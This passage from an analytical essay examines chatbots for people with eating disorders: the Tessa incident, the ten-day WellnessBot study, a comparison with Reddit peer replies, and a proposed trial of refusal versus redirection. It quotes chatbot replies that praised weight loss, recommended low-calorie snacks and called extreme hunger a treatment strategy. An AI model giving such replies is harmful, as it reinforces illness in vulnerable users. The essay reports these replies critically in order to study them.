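People used Tessa for more than a year outside the trial, and early feedback was good. In 2023, it started recommending dieting and weight loss to people who had come to an eating disorder charity for help. Winecoff and Klyman report that, according to the charity, the company running the software had replaced the prewritten replies with a generative model without telling the charity. The new model could write answers that no specialist had checked. Users discovered the problem and publicised it on social media, and the charity shut Tessa down.

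The advice may have been fine for the general public. A doctor might reasonably suggest that a patient with high blood pressure lose some weight and keep a record of meals. But Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Private Yet Social* that keeping such records can make someone with an eating disorder more preoccupied with food and exercise. Even encouragement to eat healthily can become another strict rule.

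The setting should also have changed the answer. An earlier illustrative calculation put the threshold for declining an ordinary weight-loss plan at a 20% chance that the user is ill. Most people who ask a general assistant for such a plan may fall below that threshold, but someone who asks an eating disorder charity's chatbot is very likely to be above it. The charity's name on the page is enough reason for a generative model to decline, even if it can't spot subtle signs of illness.

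Once the company replaced the chatbot's replies, the trial's good results no longer applied, even though the chatbot kept its name. AI companies replace the models behind their assistants far more often than that, so evidence that one version is safe for people with eating disorders may soon be out of date.

### Ten days with a generative chatbot

For the ten-day study mentioned earlier, Choi and colleagues built a chatbot, WellnessBot, on a version of GPT-4 and gave it to 26 women in South Korea. The women were aged 18 to 38 and came from online support groups. Some had been formally diagnosed with an eating disorder, and others identified themselves as having one. Each wrote a plan listing her goals, warning signs and ways of coping, which the chatbot could use in its replies. The researchers vetted these plans and had one woman remove the goal of losing weight.

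The women liked being able to talk without worrying about the other person's feelings, which some had found hard even with a counsellor. One said the chatbot kept her attention on herself, whereas in support groups she compared herself with other members. Another had thought of bingeing and purging as ways to relieve stress, and hadn't intended to stop until the conversations made her notice how this behaviour affected her relationships. Of the 25 women who answered the final questions, 20 found the chatbot helpful and 22 wanted to keep using a similar one.

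WellnessBot also gave replies a clinician would have stopped. It congratulated a woman whose weight had fallen since the day before, and recommended a snack because it was low in calories. It told another woman that everything she had eaten that morning was nutritious except a cookie. When a woman asked about the extreme hunger that can follow long restriction, the chatbot described this hunger as a treatment strategy.

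The chatbot suggested that one participant, a woman with anorexia, talk to her husband. He then offered to help and looked into hospitals, and the couple began reading the conversations together. But when she said she had stopped herself from eating more snacks because she had eaten a lot the day before, the chatbot told her she had done a great job.

WellnessBot's instructions said that it was talking to people with eating disorders, but it still treated weight loss and restraint as achievements, so failure to recognise the illness can't explain these replies. Newer models may do better. A rule like Anthropic's against diet figures would probably have prevented the comment about calories, but it might not have prevented the praise for going without snacks, which contained no figures.

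None of the women questioned any of these replies, although the researchers had warned them beforehand that the chatbot could give harmful advice. Several trusted it because they believed AI draws on a great deal of data. One assumed the data must include the experiences of people who had recovered. If the researchers' warning didn't make the women more critical, a small-print warning under the chat window probably won't either.

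After ten days, the women reported more confidence in treatment and less concern about their illness. Choi and colleagues present both as improvements, but the drop in concern is ambiguous. People with anorexia often worry too little about their illness, and a woman whose chatbot praises her for eating less might well feel less concerned too. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers didn't report whether the women's eating or symptoms changed.

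### Chatbots and online peers

Someone who doesn't talk to a chatbot might post in an online support group instead. *Generative AI for eating disorders* compared four models' answers to posts from Reddit's eating disorder communities with the 22,359 replies that people had written. The models' replies were generally longer and more polite, but more repetitive and less creative. The models varied in how much empathy they expressed.

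All four models produced some harmful content in the 100 replies that clinicians read. The clinicians apparently didn't check the human replies in the same way, so the study doesn't show whether the models' replies or the human ones are safer. The models answered old posts, so the people who had asked for help never read the replies, and the study couldn't measure whether the replies would have helped them.

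### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have compared refusal with redirection and then tracked what users ate, how ill they were or whether they sought help. Choi and colleagues cite a study that looked at how people react when a chatbot refuses a request and recommended offering a constructive alternative. But that study examined people's perceptions, and the trial of chatbot features found that people can prefer a feature that doesn't help them.

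Researchers could run the missing trial without giving anyone a starvation diet, because the assistant withholds the diet whether it refuses or redirects the request. They would recruit adults with an eating disorder who aren't in treatment and already use a general assistant, and give them a study version of it. A doctor would exclude anyone in immediate medical danger, and clinicians would review worrying conversations every day.

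The first time a participant asked for a very restrictive plan or for help hiding her eating, the software would assign her at random to one of two responses. In one group, the assistant would only decline, briefly and kindly, and give a helpline number. In the other, it would decline in the same words, then ask what was behind the request and offer other help. Each participant would get the same kind of response to every similar request for three months. The assistant would handle all other questions the same way in both groups.

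Assigning people to groups when they joined the study would be a mistake, because some might never make such a request. If only half did, the average difference between the groups would be half as large, and the researchers would need about four times as many people to detect it.

The main outcome would be symptoms after three months, assessed by an interviewer who didn't know which response each person had received. The researchers would also send participants short questionnaires about their eating and check clinic records to see who had started treatment. They would ask whether participants had told anyone about the illness or got a plan from another assistant or a forum. They would also have to follow people who stopped using the assistant, because a refusal might do the most harm to those who leave.

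The trial would need roughly 390 people in each group, slightly more than the Tessa trial had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in *d*, which is about the size of Tessa's effect on worries about weight and shape. The same number would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of people who start treatment.

The result would be the first direct estimate of *B*, the term in the earlier formula for how much further conversation helps someone who is ill. If *B* is negative, a brief refusal would be better for these users, even if they enjoyed the conversation. People who volunteer knowing that clinicians might read what they write are probably less secretive than many who make these requests. An AI company could partly correct for this by randomly assigning the two responses to its ordinary adult users and inviting them to take a follow-up survey, although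 those who most wanted to hide their illness would be the least likely to reply.
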